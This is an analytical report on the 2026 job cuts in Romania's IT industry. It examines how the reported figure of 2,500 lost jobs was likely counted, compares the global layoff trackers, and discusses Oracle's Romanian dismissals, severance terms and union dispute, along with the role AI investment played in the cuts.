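# Romania's IT job cuts in 2026 and the role of AI

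## How Romania's IT industry earns its money

Romania's information technology (IT) industry writes, tests and maintains software, mostly for companies in other countries. Romanian IT companies employed about 196,000 people in 2024. In October 2026 Romanian media reported that employers had cut more than 2,500 IT jobs that year, while technology companies worldwide were cutting staff and spending heavily on AI. Many of the decisions behind the Romanian cuts were made abroad, because much of the industry's money comes from there.

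Western European and American companies sent work to Romania largely because it cost less there. They found technical universities in Bucharest, Cluj, Iași and Timișoara, graduates who spoke English and often French, German or Italian, and salaries well below those at home. An income-tax exemption for IT staff, which the government has since ended, lowered the cost further. Most of the growth was in outsourcing, according to Mihai Matei, vice-president of ANIS, the employers' association of the software and services industry, as reported in Digi Economic's *Industria IT din România a ajuns la 250.000 de specialiști* (2026). Outsourcing means doing work under contract for a client company, and in Romania this was mostly software work for foreign clients.

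Romanian programmers are no longer especially cheap by local standards. The industry's average gross salary passed 15,000 lei (roughly EUR 3,000) a month in 2024, according to Outsourcing Today's *ANIS industry study*. Personnel costs were 38.4% of turnover, the highest share of any sector.

*Impactul industriei IT&C asupra economiei românești* (Istudor, Davidescu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Bucharest economists that ANIS paid for, ranked Romania's regions by the weight of IT services in the local economy. Bucharest came first, followed by the North-West, which includes Cluj, and the West, which includes Timișoara. The North-East, which includes Iași, came fifth. The method favors Bucharest because it assigns a company's whole turnover to the region of its registered office, even when many of its programmers work in Cluj or Iași.

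### Three kinds of employer

A captive centre is an office in Romania that belongs to a multinational and works only for that company. Oracle, the American database and cloud company, has one in Bucharest. The parent company usually covers the centre's costs and adds a small agreed margin. Headquarters decides how many people work there when it divides its worldwide budget among products and countries, and the Romanian managers mostly carry out that decision. Because the profit comes from the agreed margin, a centre can report a profit in Romania every year and still lose a whole team if headquarters no longer wants what that team is building.

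An outsourcing firm hires programmers and sells their work to other companies. The most important example for 2026 is Endava, a London-based software services group with a large Romanian staff. Clients commonly pay for hours worked. The firm's management sets the headcount, but in practice its choices are limited. When a client cancels a project, the income stops while the salaries continue, so the firm must find those programmers other work, pay them while it looks, or let them go.

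Companies that make their own products sell licences or subscriptions to many customers. Bitdefender, which makes antivirus software, and UiPath, which makes software for automating office tasks, both began in Bucharest. Customers pay for the product rather than the hours spent programming it, and the company's managers and investors decide how many people it needs. If a job that used to take 1,000 hours now takes 600, the product maker keeps the saving, whereas an outsourcing firm that bills by the hour loses 400 hours of income unless it finds more work or raises its rate.

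Official statistics do not separate captive centres from outsourcing firms. Both mostly write software to order, and an invoice to a parent company in California counts as a sale to a foreign client, just like an invoice to an unrelated German bank. Istudor and colleagues instead surveyed 1,017 IT companies about their own activity. On average, the companies classed 37% of it as outsourcing and 42% as development. The researchers then applied these averages to the turnover of the whole industry, which is unreliable because a simple average gives a firm of two people the same weight as a firm of 2,000. The "development" category also doesn't show who owns the finished software.

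### Turnover and workforce

IT and communications companies had a combined turnover of EUR 23.6 billion in 2024, Outsourcing Today reported from that year's ANIS study. IT companies accounted for EUR 17.7 billion of this. Their turnover had grown by more than 13% in a year, though Romania Insider put the real growth at only 7–8% in *ANIS cautiously optimistic for Romania's IT market after under-potential growth in 2024*. Growth slowed further in 2025, when turnover in computer and IT services rose by 1.5% in the first nine months, according to the official data in Ionescu (2025), *Business in market services provided to enterprises increased by 1.3%*.

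Very few Romanian IT companies are large enough for their job cuts to make the news. Istudor and colleagues counted 45,467 IT companies in 2023, almost all of them with a turnover below EUR 1 million. Only 426 had a turnover above EUR 5 million.

The number of people in the industry depends on who is counted. Matei said in June 2026 that Romania had about 250,000 IT specialists, but gave no breakdown (Agerpres, *România are circa 250.000 de specialiști în IT*, 2026). His figure probably includes telecommunications. In 2023, IT companies had 190,152 employees and telecommunications companies had 55,523, according to Istudor and colleagues. That is about 246,000 people in total, nearly 25,000 of whom worked in call centres.

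IT companies alone had a workforce of 195,929 in 2024. This figure is the better base for judging job cuts because it has a clear definition and date, and it leaves out call-centre operators and telephone networks. However, it also leaves out programmers who work for banks, shops or factories, and self-employed IT workers, of whom there were 12,678 in 2023. Losing 1,000 jobs would reduce this workforce by about 0.5%.

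### Why the shares of GDP differ

Published figures for the industry's share of gross domestic product (GDP) range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they differ in what they include.

| Share of GDP | Year measured | Activities included | Effects included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.01% | 2024 | IT companies only | Direct |
| 6.67% | 2024 | IT and communications | Direct |
| 7.99% | 2021 | IT, telecommunications, call centres, computer repair, manufacture of communications equipment | Direct |
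| 14.16% | 2021 | The same as for 7.99% | Direct, indirect and induced |

The 8% that Matei quoted in June 2026 matches the figure for 2021. *Romania's IT&C sector close to 8% of GDP* (Business Forum, 2025) had used it over a year earlier. In February 2026, ANIS said "more than 7%" (Agerpres, *IT sector contributing 7pct to Romania's GDP formation*), although its own latest study had put the share at 6.67%. Seceleanu (2025), in *ANIS Survey*, gave 7.11% for 2022 and attributed the fall since then to the communications side.

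The jump from 8% to 14% comes from a model. Istudor and colleagues used official tables of purchases between industries to estimate the indirect effect, meaning the business that IT and telecommunications companies bring to their suppliers (2.74% of GDP), and the induced effect, meaning what employees along the supply chain spend from their wages (3.42%). In this model, one extra leu of demand for IT services produces 1.42 lei of output across the economy when suppliers are included, and 1.95 lei when household spending is added. Such estimates are legitimate, but every industry has suppliers and employees who shop, so counting these effects for every industry would give shares that add up to far more than 100%. The problem is more visible in the regional calculation, which puts the total contribution of IT services in the Bucharest region at 126% of the region's GDP.

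Even the direct shares overstate the industry's contribution to GDP. For 2021 the researchers divided the industry's output by GDP, and the 2024 figures are consistent with the same method. Banca Națională a României (2025), in *Balanța de plăți și poziția investițională internațională a României*, put the 2024 current-account deficit at EUR 28.9 billion, or 8.2% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about EUR 352 billion. A turnover of EUR 23.6 billion is 6.7% of that.

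But GDP measures value added, not turnover. A company that bills a client EUR 100 and pays EUR 30 of it to subcontractors and suppliers adds EUR 70. Istudor and colleagues used company accounts to calculate that IT added 50.9 billion lei in 2023 and telecommunications about 12.4 billion lei. Together, that is roughly 4% of that year's GDP, with IT alone a little over 3%. This is a rough estimate, because national accounts use other methods and could give a different result. The share is well below 8%, but it is still a large contribution from an industry of this size.

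### Dependence on foreign buyers

The best evidence on the industry's clients is Institutul Național de Statistică's *Activitatea de servicii pentru întreprinderi în anul 2023*, an official survey of companies with at least 20 staff. In 2023 IT companies of that size had a turnover of 58 billion lei, 61.7% of it from clients abroad. Clients elsewhere in the European Union paid 20.5 billion lei and clients outside it paid 15.3 billion. The survey leaves out small firms, which bring in a little over a quarter of the turnover in IT services and may well earn a larger share of their income from Romanian clients.

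The foreign share was only about 52% a year earlier, according to the Institutul Național de Statistică's *Activitatea de servicii pentru întreprinderi în anul 2022*. Sales to EU clients rose by two-thirds between the two surveys, while sales within Romania fell. That is a large change for one year, especially one of slower demand, and changes in which companies the survey covered or how they classified their clients may explain part of it. It is safer to put the foreign share between half and two-thirds than at exactly 61.7%.

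Trade figures give an estimate in the same range. Romania exported services worth EUR 39.6 billion in 2024, according to Banca Națională a României, and Outsourcing Today put the share of IT and communications at 25.6%, or about EUR 10.1 billion. If nearly all of it came from IT companies, they earned about 57% of their turnover abroad. In the first seven months of 2025, IT and communications became the country's largest exporter of services.

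Germany bought 18.9% of all Romanian services exports in 2024, and the Netherlands, the United States, France and the United Kingdom bought about 8% each. These shares include road haulage and tourism as well as software, so they are only a rough guide to who buys Romanian IT. Buyers outside the EU supplied 43% of the IT industry's foreign revenue in the 2023 survey, compared with a third for services exports as a whole. Sales to a single country can fall quickly. British purchases of all Romanian services fell by 27% in 2024, from EUR 4.1 billion to EUR 3.0 billion, while American purchases rose by 13%.

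These buyers mainly pay for software written to order. Companies whose main business is custom software had a turnover of EUR 8.87 billion in 2023, or 57% of all IT turnover, according to Istudor and colleagues. Publishers of software other than games, the closest category to makers of their own products, had EUR 1.7 billion, or 11%. The gap in jobs is wider, with about 115,000 employees at custom software companies and 15,000 at publishers. Romania Insider reported that custom software turnover grew to EUR 9.6 billion in 2024. The official survey sorts revenue by type of service instead of by company, and its split is slightly more even, with 47% from programming services and 14% from software publishing.

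Neither split gives the exact number of people who work on products that a Romanian company owns. A captive centre may spend years on one of its parent's best-selling products, but the parent owns the result. Ownership matters more for employment than how the work is labelled, because the client or parent can move the work to another country, or stop it, and keep the software. Few Romanian firms have a successful product of their own to fall back on.

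This dependence showed in 2023, when growth in IT turnover dropped from 33% to 12% and the number of employees fell by 5%, the first decline in the series. ANIS attributed the slowdown to weaker global demand for IT services, and noted that an industry of net exporters is fully exposed to such a change.

### Gross cuts and net employment change

Reports of lost jobs use two measures that are easy to confuse. Gross cuts are the job cuts employers announce, without subtracting hires elsewhere. Net employment change is the change in the number of people employed between two dates.

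A hypothetical town has 1,000 IT employees in January. A captive centre announces 100 job cuts and carries them out. An outsourcing firm hires 60 people, some of them from the captive centre. Ten people resign from a product maker, which does not replace them. In December the town has 950 IT employees. Gross cuts are 100 and the net change is minus 50. The ten unfilled posts appear only in the net figure, because nobody announced them.

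The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the outsourcing firm had hired 150 people, its employment would have risen by 40 in a year when the local press reported 100 lost jobs. Employment also falls without any announced cuts when companies stop hiring and don't replace people who leave. Romanian IT companies had 10,477 fewer employees in 2023 than in 2022, and 5,777 more in 2024 than in 2023. Both are net figures, so they don't measure how many people lost their jobs.

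## Where the figure of 2,500 comes from and what it counts

The October figure of more than 2,500 lost IT jobs is almost certainly a count of gross cuts. Its list of firms, its compiler, the months it covers and the point at which a job was counted as lost are all unverified. Other records of layoffs in Romania suggest what such a number can include and what it probably leaves out.

The total depends on when job cuts are counted, because months can pass between an announcement and the last departure. StartupCafe's *Oracle face concedieri în România* (25 June 2026), citing the business news site Profit.ro, reported that Oracle planned to dismiss 526 people in Romania, with two months' notice. Eurofound, the EU agency that keeps the European Restructuring Monitor, gives 30 September as the expected end date. A July tally of completed departures would therefore have left out all 526 people,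 even though their dismissals had already been announced.

Oracle's cut equals about 21% of 2,500. If the October figure includes it, nearly 2,000 jobs must have come from other employers. Reported cuts at the online retailer eMAG, the game maker Playtika and the car-electronics group Aumovio are obvious candidates, though it is debatable whether all of those jobs belong to the IT industry. *O mare companie de IT din România concediază sute de angajați* (Negrea, 2026) reported on 13 November that about 300 people would leave Endava in the following weeks, so the company's latest round came too late to be included.

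The number 2,500 also appears in reports of Oracle's job cuts in India. Those are different jobs, and the match is presumably a coincidence.

### Collective dismissals

The most reliable records come from collective dismissals. The Romanian Labour Code defines these by how many people an employer dismisses within 30 calendar days for reasons unrelated to them personally, such as the closure of a team.

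| Employer's workforce | Dismissals that make it collective |
|---|---|
| 21 to 99 | At least 10 |
| 100 to 299 | At least 10% of employees |
| 300 or more | At least 30 |

An employer that plans to reach the threshold must first consult the union or the employees' representatives, and tell them in writing why it wants to cut jobs, how many it wants to cut, and how it will choose whom to dismiss. It sends a copy to the local labour inspectorate and employment agency. If it goes ahead, it must notify both offices again at least 30 calendar days before it issues the dismissal decisions. Each dismissed employee then gets at least 20 working days' notice.

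That minimum notice also applies to individual dismissals, whatever the employer's size. The duties to consult staff and notify the authorities never apply to employers with 20 or fewer employees. Most Romanian IT companies are probably that small, because nearly all of the roughly 45,000 have a turnover below EUR 1 million, and 20 employees on the industry's average gross salary cost about EUR 720,000 a year.

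Larger companies can stay under the threshold too. A company with 1,000 employees can dismiss 29 people in March and another 29 in May. The thresholds also apply to each employer separately, and multinationals often have several legal entities in Romania. Eurofound's record of the Oracle cut lists at least three entities. A group with four companies of 300 people each could dismiss 20 from each company, and the 80 dismissals would not count as a collective dismissal.

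The notices also cover many more people than employers go on to dismiss. From January to August 2026, 208 employers across all industries gave notice of plans to dismiss 22,146 people. In the same months, employers dismissed 10,451 people in collective dismissals, according to employment agency data in *Concedierile în România au crescut cu 26% în primele zece luni* (Dima, 2026), which took the data from the news site Economedia. The proportion was almost the same a year earlier, when employers gave notice of 17,201 dismissals and completed 8,251.

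Some of the gap is delay, since a notice in July may lead to dismissals in September. But employers also scale back their plans, and some people agree to leave before the dismissal takes effect. If the October figure came from notices and IT companies behaved like other employers, fewer than 1,200 of the 2,500 people would have lost their jobs through collective dismissal by the same date. This estimate is rough because IT companies may carry out a larger or smaller share of the dismissals they announce.

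The agency's data make it unlikely that the 2,500 are all completed collective dismissals. If they were, they would make up 24% of the national total for the first eight months. Hodea (2026) reported in *Peste 10.000 de români au fost concediați în 2026* that the car industry was among those cutting staff that year. Bucharest had 3,583 completed collective dismissals, including 1,265 in gambling and betting, 584 in secretarial services, and 416 in the repair and installation of machinery. That leaves 1,318 for all other activities in Bucharest, the city with the most IT jobs.

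Oracle's figure of 526 dismissals would have been the third-largest item on that Bucharest list, but it does not appear there. Oracle may not have completed the dismissals by the end of August, or the agency may have recorded them under several activities because several Oracle companies were involved. The published list also covers only some of the affected activities.

It can be unclear which months a press figure covers, even when its source is official. On 29 October, before the tenth month was over, the television news site Observator News reported that dismissals had risen by 26% in the first ten months of 2026. Dima found no national table for that period, but the data for January to August show a rise of 26.7%, so the ten-month figure may well be the eight-month one mislabelled. A total for IT cuts "in 2026" published in October could also cover only the months to August.

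### The European Restructuring Monitor

The European Restructuring Monitor has a higher threshold than Romanian law. It records plans to cut or create at least 100 jobs, or plans that affect at least 10% of the workforce at a site with more than 250 employees. In 2025 the car-lighting company Hella planned to close a research centre in Iași and dismiss 66 people, according to the news summary site informat.ro. Hella notified the labour inspectorate, but the cut was probably too small for the Monitor to record.

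The Monitor is also a weak check on a press tally, because Eurofound builds its entries from national media and company websites. Its figure for Oracle is the same 526 that Profit.ro reported. Oracle had not publicly confirmed how many jobs it was cutting in Romania when The Next Web published *Oracle cuts about 500 jobs in Romania as AI restructuring rolls on* (2026) on the day of the announcement. A press report and a Monitor entry may therefore look like two confirmations when both come from the same leak.

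Every entry in the Monitor has an announcement date, an expected end date, a number of jobs and an industry code, so anyone can see which year and industry a cut belongs to. Adding up the Romanian entries under computer programming would give a clearly defined total, but it would miss most small and medium-sized cuts.

### Departures that no one announces

A company can lose a large part of its workforce without filing a notice, because many departures do not count as dismissals. An employer can offer several months' salary to anyone who signs an agreement to end their contract, which the law treats as leaving by mutual consent. Fixed-term contracts can expire. A company can also stop giving work to self-employed programmers, who have commercial contracts rather than employment contracts.

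Unfilled vacancies are even harder to count. The Romanian economy had 4,300 fewer vacancies than a year earlier, according to Financiarul's *Concedierile colective au lăsat 10.451 de oameni fără serviciu în opt luni* (2026). In *Alertă în industria românească de IT*, Barză (2026) described frozen salaries and poor prospects for juniors in IT alongside the layoffs. A layoff tally doesn't include graduates who don't find a first job or employees who stay on without a pay rise.

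ZF Corporate's *Ce arată analiza datelor pentru 25.000 de companii de IT*, which covers changes in employment in 2025, is the best guide to how much a press tally misses. The headline gives 12,478 dismissals, 11,193 hires and a net gain of 1,285 jobs. The first two labels must be the wrong way round, since a net gain requires more hires than losses. IT companies therefore lost 11,193 jobs in a year when their total employment grew. The losses probably include resignations and retirements, so they are not a count of layoffs, but they are more than four times the October figure for 2026.

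The 500 IT companies with the highest turnover gained a net 1,909 jobs in 2025, so the remaining companies lost a net 624. Cuts at these smaller firms are the least likely to be reported to a labour office or covered by a newspaper.

### Which jobs count as IT, and in which year

eMAG employs programmers, but it also has office staff who buy goods, plan advertising and handle accounts. If it cuts 100 office jobs, a tally of IT jobs could reasonably include all of them, none of them or only the programmers. It depends on whether the compiler counts by the employer's industry or by the employee's occupation. Official statistics class eMAG as a retailer, so by industry none of its programmers would count, while a receptionist at Oracle would. By occupation it would be the other way round. Press tallies seldom keep to either rule, because companies usually announce a total without saying what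 the people did.

Car electronics jobs are harder to classify. Engineers at Aumovio and similar companies write software for brakes, displays and engine controls, and could often do the same work at an outsourcing firm, but their jobs depend heavily on how many cars European manufacturers sell. In 2025 employers in Iași gave notice of plans to dismiss nearly 1,500 people, most of them in software, informat.ro reported. The total included hundreds of jobs at Amazon's development centre and 66 at Hella, and the report named the European car industry's troubles as one of the causes. Including car electronics cuts in an IT total is defensible as a way to count software engineers looking for work, but misleading as a measure of how demand for IT services has changed.

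Cuts made around the start of the year are also hard to assign to one year. Oracle cut about 400 jobs in Romania in late 2025, according to The Next Web, before the June 2026 round. Anyone whose notice period ran into January would count as a 2025 cut by announcement date and a 2026 cut by departure date. A compiler who included both rounds in full would have about 926 jobs from Oracle alone, or 37% of the 2,500. The same could have happened with the notices in Iași.

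### The share of the workforce

The 2,500 jobs are 1% of the 250,000 IT specialists that ANIS quotes. They are about 1.3% of the 195,929 people who worked for IT companies in 2024, which is the better base. Both percentages describe gross cuts, not the net change in employment.

The doubtful cases don't change the scale much. If a quarter of the 2,500 jobs were outside the industry or belonged to 2025, the share would drop to just under 1%. If the true number of layoffs were twice as high because small firms weren't counted, it would be about 2.6%. The effects are more serious in a city where one large employer closes a team, because hundreds of people with similar skills then apply for the same vacancies.

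### The global layoff trackers

Technology companies worldwide had announced 196,349 layoffs in 2026 by 23 October, according to a tracker run by the job-search site TrueUp (Gonzales, *Tech Layoffs 2026*, 2026). The total is almost the same as the workforce of Romania's IT companies, but this is a coincidence. TrueUp includes non-technical jobs and cuts that companies have announced but not yet made. A week later, Qué!'s *Los despidos tecnológicos de 2026 rozan los 197.000* (2026) gave a total of just over 197,000.

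Other trackers give much lower totals, partly because they stop earlier or cover only the United States.

| Compiler | Job cuts in 2026 | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueUp | 196,349 | To 23 October | Technology companies worldwide |
| TradingPlatforms | 163,427 | To 8 August | Technology companies worldwide |
| Layoffs.fyi | Over 124,000 | To 2 August | Technology companies worldwide |
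| Crunchbase | At least 94,046 | January to August | Technology workers in the US |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Over 52,000 | January to March | Technology employers based in the US |

The two early-August totals still differ by about 39,000. The lower one comes from Layoffs.fyi. Dexter (2026) reported in *ИИ забирает работу?* that this count had already passed the site's total of about 122,000 for all of 2025. The higher one, given in IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026), comes from the website TradingPlatforms. According to ITEdgeNews, TradingPlatforms' researchers combined several trackers, including TrueUp's, with the notices that US employers file with state governments before large layoffs. Combining lists picks up companies that one tracker missed, but it can also count the same layoff twice if the lists describe it differently.

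Trackers also have to decide what to do when a company gives no number. In October 2026 eBay said it would cut about 9% of its workforce but gave no headcount, and Reuters estimated the cut at about 1,100 jobs. Amazon confirmed cuts in two divisions but gave no totals, and people familiar with the decisions told Reuters that the cuts came to fewer than 1,250 jobs altogether. EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026) described how the Indian business channel NDTV Profit combined company disclosures, press estimates and tracker entries to reach its total for that month. The tally counts eBay's cuts in October 2026, although eBay expects to make most of them in early 2027. The Romanian figure may well combine sources in much the same way.

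Crunchbase's lower total covers only American workers. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, counts announcements by employers based in the United States. Its technology figure of more than 52,000 covers only the first quarter, according to Bloomberg's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026).

Press reports often don't say which tracker a number came from. In Romania, Capital's *Valul de concedieri din tehnologie continuă în 2026* reported more than 160,000 layoffs by the middle of the year, close to TradingPlatforms' count and far above that of Layoffs.fyi. In mid-September, CNews' *ИТ-компании избавляются от сотрудников* (2026) projected almost 130,000 layoffs for the whole of 2026. Layoffs.fyi's count was already within 6,000 of that on 2 August, and CNews reported more than 6,000 layoffs in the first ten days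 of September alone, so its projection must come from a narrower or outdated count.

The trackers' figures for AI are even less comparable. TradingPlatforms found that companies or reports had cited AI as a factor in 91,215 of its 163,427 job cuts, or 56%. Layoffs.fyi linked AI to 33% of layoffs in 2026, up from 1% in 2024, but that is a share of layoff events, so a cut of 50 jobs counts the same as one of 5,000. Its founder, Roger Lee, said that even the largest layoffs linked to AI did not establish that AI had taken over the dismissed employees' tasks. *Restructurări majore în companiile de IT* (Mareș, 2026) reports that Challenger counted 121,401 cuts that employers attributed to AI by the end of October. That count covers every American industry, not only technology.

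Romania's 2,500 jobs equal about 1.3% of TrueUp's total, but adding the two figures could count some jobs twice. When a multinational announces a worldwide cut, the total normally includes its Romanian employees, so a tracker may already have counted Oracle's 526. Cuts at a small Romanian company that no foreign outlet reported are probably missing from every global count.

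## Cuts at Oracle and other companies' own offices

On the morning of 25 June 2026, Oracle began telling employees in Romania that it was eliminating their jobs. Within hours, Hostiuc reported in *Oracle Romania Set to Lay Off another 500 Employees*, for the business daily Ziarul Financiar, that 500 people would lose their jobs immediately. Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2026) gives the more exact figure of 526 and lists the four companies involved: Oracle Romania, Oracle Global Services and two with "Sovereign Cloud" in their names. The stated reason was an internal review of team structures, meant to remove overlap.

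It is unclear how many of the 526 were programmers. HRKatha, an Indian human resources news site, reported that the cut affected engineering, customer-facing, support and back-office roles, but did not say how many of each were cut. Oracle (2026) stated in its annual report that 43,000 of its 141,000 employees worldwide worked in research and development, 34,000 in services and 25,000 in sales and marketing. The Romanian offices may have a very different mix.

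### The share of Oracle's Romanian staff

Three of the four companies had a combined 4,288 employees in 2025. StartupCafe listed 1,902 at Oracle Romania, 1,749 at Oracle Global Services and 637 at Oracle Sovereign Cloud. The June cut equals 12.3% of that total.

The base of 4,288 is inexact. The Next Web treated it as the number at the end of 2025, but StartupCafe described the Oracle Romania figure as an average for the year, and the other two figures may also be averages. The total also leaves out the fourth company. In a public tax report, Oracle (2025) listed further Romanian businesses, including Cerner România and GlobalFood Tech.

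Another estimate of the base starts from the previous round. Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2025) put Oracle's Romanian staff at more than 4,400 in November 2025, when the company was about to cut 404 jobs. Subtracting those leaves about 4,000, which is also The Next Web's figure for the workforce in June. The second cut was 13% of that workforce. The two rounds total 930 jobs, or 21% of the staff Oracle had before the first one. These are gross cuts, and Oracle may have hired people between the rounds.

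Oracle's worldwide headcount fell from about 162,000 to 141,000 in the year to 31 May 2026, a drop of 13%. The June cut in Romania was also 13%, but it came after that year had ended. Only the first Romanian round, which removed about 9% of the local staff, falls within the same twelve months. Romania therefore probably lost a smaller share of its jobs than Oracle as a whole until May, and then caught up in June. The comparison is rough because the worldwide figure is a net change that includes resignations and new hires.

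### When the first round took place

Eurofound gives three dates for the announcement of Oracle's first round of cuts. Its *Oracle, Internal restructuring in World* (2025) includes the 404 Romanian jobs in a worldwide programme that Oracle announced on 5 September 2025. Its 2025 Romanian factsheet gives the date as 6 November, and the June 2026 factsheet gives it as December.

All three dates could be right if they refer to different steps. Oracle started the global programme in September and probably announced the Romanian number in November. The 30-day wait before it could issue dismissal decisions would then have ended on 6 December at the earliest. Eurofound doesn't explain the dates, so this is only the most likely reading.

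Most of the 404 job cuts could count as 2026 cuts if they are dated by when employees left. Eurofound expected the Romanian cuts to be finished by 31 December 2025, but Oracle gave employees two months' notice. That notice would have ended in the first days of January if it began in early November, or in February if it began in December.

The same steps fit the June round. Thirty days from 25 June is 25 July, and two months' notice from then ends on 25 September, just before the 30 September end date in Eurofound's record. This would explain why the employment agency's list of completed dismissals up to August has no entry matching Oracle's cut.

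### Notice and severance pay

Oracle put the dismissed employees on garden leave for two months, on full pay but not working. That is about twice the legal minimum notice. StartupCafe, citing a document that Profit.ro had obtained, reported severance of three to 12 monthly salaries, depending on length of service.

The range was the same in 2025. Eurofound recorded that employees with up to three years at Oracle received three salaries, and those with at least 11.5 years received 12. That fits a rule of one salary per year of service, rounded to the nearest year, with a minimum of three and a maximum of 12.

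Employees described a more generous formula in June 2026. Oracle offered one month's pay for each full year of service plus about three more months' pay, according to HRD's *Oracle job cuts hit Romania again as AI restructuring widens*, which relied on accounts in The Times of India. Someone with eight years at the company would get eight months' pay under the first formula and about 11 under the second. Oracle has not publicly confirmed either.

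Either way, the terms were much better than those Oracle offered in September 2026, when it began another round of layoffs in the United States and India. The Pioneer's *Oracle begins fresh round of layoffs, India product engineering teams worst hit* (2026) reported severance of four weeks' pay plus one week for each year worked, or 12 weeks for someone with eight years. According to the notices, employees' last working day was the day the notices were sent.

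The Romanian cut may have cost Oracle roughly 79 million lei (EUR 16 million). Oracle's employees worldwide have been with the company for about eight years on average. If that is also true in Romania, the average dismissed employee received eight salaries in severance and two during garden leave. At the industry's average gross salary of 15,000 lei a month, that comes to 150,000 lei for each of the 526 people. Oracle probably pays above the average, so the real cost may be higher.

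Giving the laid-off staff ten months' pay costs Oracle about as much as paying their salaries until late April 2027, so the cut saves no money before then. Such terms make little sense for a short drop in work, and suggest that Oracle expected to do without these jobs permanently or to fill them somewhere cheaper.

### What the Romanian accounts can show

Oracle's three main Romanian companies had combined revenue of about 1.79 billion lei (EUR 354.8 million) in 2025, 7.5% more than in 2024, The Next Web reported. They made a combined net loss of 34.8 million lei, after a small profit the year before. Oracle Romania and Oracle Sovereign Cloud both moved into loss, while Oracle Global Services, which was already losing money, lost more.

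These figures don't reliably show whether a captive centre was growing or failing when it cut staff, because the parent company usually covers the centre's costs. When salaries or rents go up, the centre bills the parent more, and its revenue rises even if nobody outside the company has bought anything extra.

Dismissals can raise revenue in the same way. Under the same assumptions, severance for the 404 people in the first round would have cost about 48 million lei, and the companies would normally have recorded it in 2025. Revenue grew by about 125 million lei that year. If the parent reimbursed the severance, the reimbursement would account for nearly two-fifths of that growth. Otherwise, the severance alone would exceed the combined loss. The published totals don't show whether the parent reimbursed it.

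The accounts probably also mix two kinds of business, since Oracle's annual report describes both foreign subsidiaries that sell and support its products in their own countries and a global workforce that serves customers elsewhere. Revenue per employee in Romania was about 417,000 lei, more than twice the industry's average annual salary of 180,000 lei. Higher pay at Oracle could explain part of the gap, and sales to Romanian customers or other costs that the companies pass on to the parent could explain the rest.

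The accounts show fairly well how many people the operation employs and how much money passes through it. They don't show whether a product that a Bucharest team worked on made a profit, because Oracle earns that money from customers all over the world and records most of it elsewhere. The combined loss is weak evidence about why the jobs went, because it was only about 2% of revenue and different pricing of work between Oracle's own companies could easily have turned it into a profit.

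### How Oracle decided on the cut

An anonymous former employee told Ziarul Financiar that the June cut was part of a restructuring from Oracle's previous fiscal year, which ended on 31 May, and that Oracle had listed the employees to be cut as early as spring. The Next Web repeated this account, but that person is its only source.

Oracle first set aside about $1.6 billion for restructuring in the fiscal year and raised this to $2.1 billion in March 2026, according to CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth*. It had recorded $982 million of the cost by the end of February. It then began notifying thousands of employees worldwide of layoffs, according to Fox Business' *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push*, which cites a CNBC story.

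By the end of May, Oracle's restructuring costs for the year had reached $1.8 billion, compared with $374 million a year earlier, according to HR Brew. That left about $300 million of the $2.1 billion plan unspent. *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Oracle had recorded nearly all of the $2.1 billion by September. The Romanian cut came between those dates, when Oracle was spending money it had already set aside. The estimated EUR 16 million would be around a twentieth of what was left.

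None of this shows who chose the 526 people. Headquarters may have picked whole teams, or given each country a target and let local managers choose whom to cut. But the total budget, the timing and the general aim came from a worldwide plan. The annual report gives AI as one of several reasons for the workforce reductions. Verdict lists management changes, strategy and acquisitions among the others. Oracle was also spending heavily on data centres at the time.

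More cuts could follow. On 11 September, Oracle raised the cost of the plan by $700 million, to about $2.8 billion, to cover further actions it expected to take. The next round began in the United States three days later. In *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, Millward (2026) found that employees from a wide range of products and functions had announced their departure on LinkedIn. The Pioneer passed on internal estimates of 7,000 to 10,000 job cuts worldwide. Neither account mentions Romania.

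Romanian employees might appear among the cuts later in any case, because European law slows dismissals. Stanciuc used Romania to illustrate the EU rules on collective dismissals, which require consultation and notice, much like the Romanian Labour Code. In October 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that dismissals are invalid if the employer failed to notify the authorities, and that the employer can't correct this afterwards. Oracle therefore has a strong reason to follow the formal steps in Romania, even when it has already decided how much it wants to save.

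### The dispute over consultation

The formal steps may also explain why the June emails confused people. Oracle sent them in batches, HRKatha reported, and some described the changes as "proposed", so employees couldn't tell whether the decision was final. Some still had working accounts after Oracle told them their roles were gone. A lawyer would recommend the cautious wording, because an employer that has to consult before deciding can hardly call a dismissal final on the first day. But it must have sounded odd to employees who had heard that the list was months old.

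In July 2026 the union confederation Blocul Național Sindical (BNS) accused Oracle Global Services Romania of avoiding collective bargaining, failing to consult employees and dismissing union leaders, according to Capital's *Oracle este acuzată că blochează dialogul social*. The union of Oracle's Romanian employees had first asked for negotiations in July 2025. BNS counted six formal requests over nearly a year and said Oracle never set a date for a first meeting.

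Oracle replied in May 2026 that its position should not be taken as a refusal to negotiate. BNS said the reply got the union's name wrong and led to nothing. BNS complained to the Bucharest labour inspectorate, which did not answer within the legal deadline, and then to the national labour inspection authority. It also raised the case with Roxana Mînzatu, the European commissioner responsible for jobs and social rights.

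These are one side's accusations, and they concern both the duty to bargain over a collective agreement, which covers general pay and conditions, and the separate duty to consult staff before a collective dismissal. The October 2025 court ruling concerned a third duty, to notify the authorities, so it would not by itself make the Oracle dismissals invalid even if BNS is right. The dispute does make it less likely that employees had much influence on the size of the cut.

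### eMAG, Playtika and Aumovio

The online retailer eMAG cut about 300 jobs, or 3% of its workforce, citing a decline in consumer spending. Eurofound's *eMAG, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2026) records that most of the jobs were in showrooms, several of which eMAG was closing, and in content processing, which presumably means preparing product pages. Few of the people who lost them were probably programmers. eMAG is also a Romanian retailer, not a captive centre, so its sales depend on what shoppers in the region can afford.

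eMAG planned to invest 1.2 billion lei in the same year, mainly in logistics, with 200 million lei for AI. The company was therefore moving money between activities as well as saving it. It said that it expected no further restructuring in 2026. The timing is uncertain, because Eurofound dates the announcement to 20 May 2026 and the end of the layoffs to 30 April, three weeks earlier. The cut itself clearly belongs to the first half of the year.

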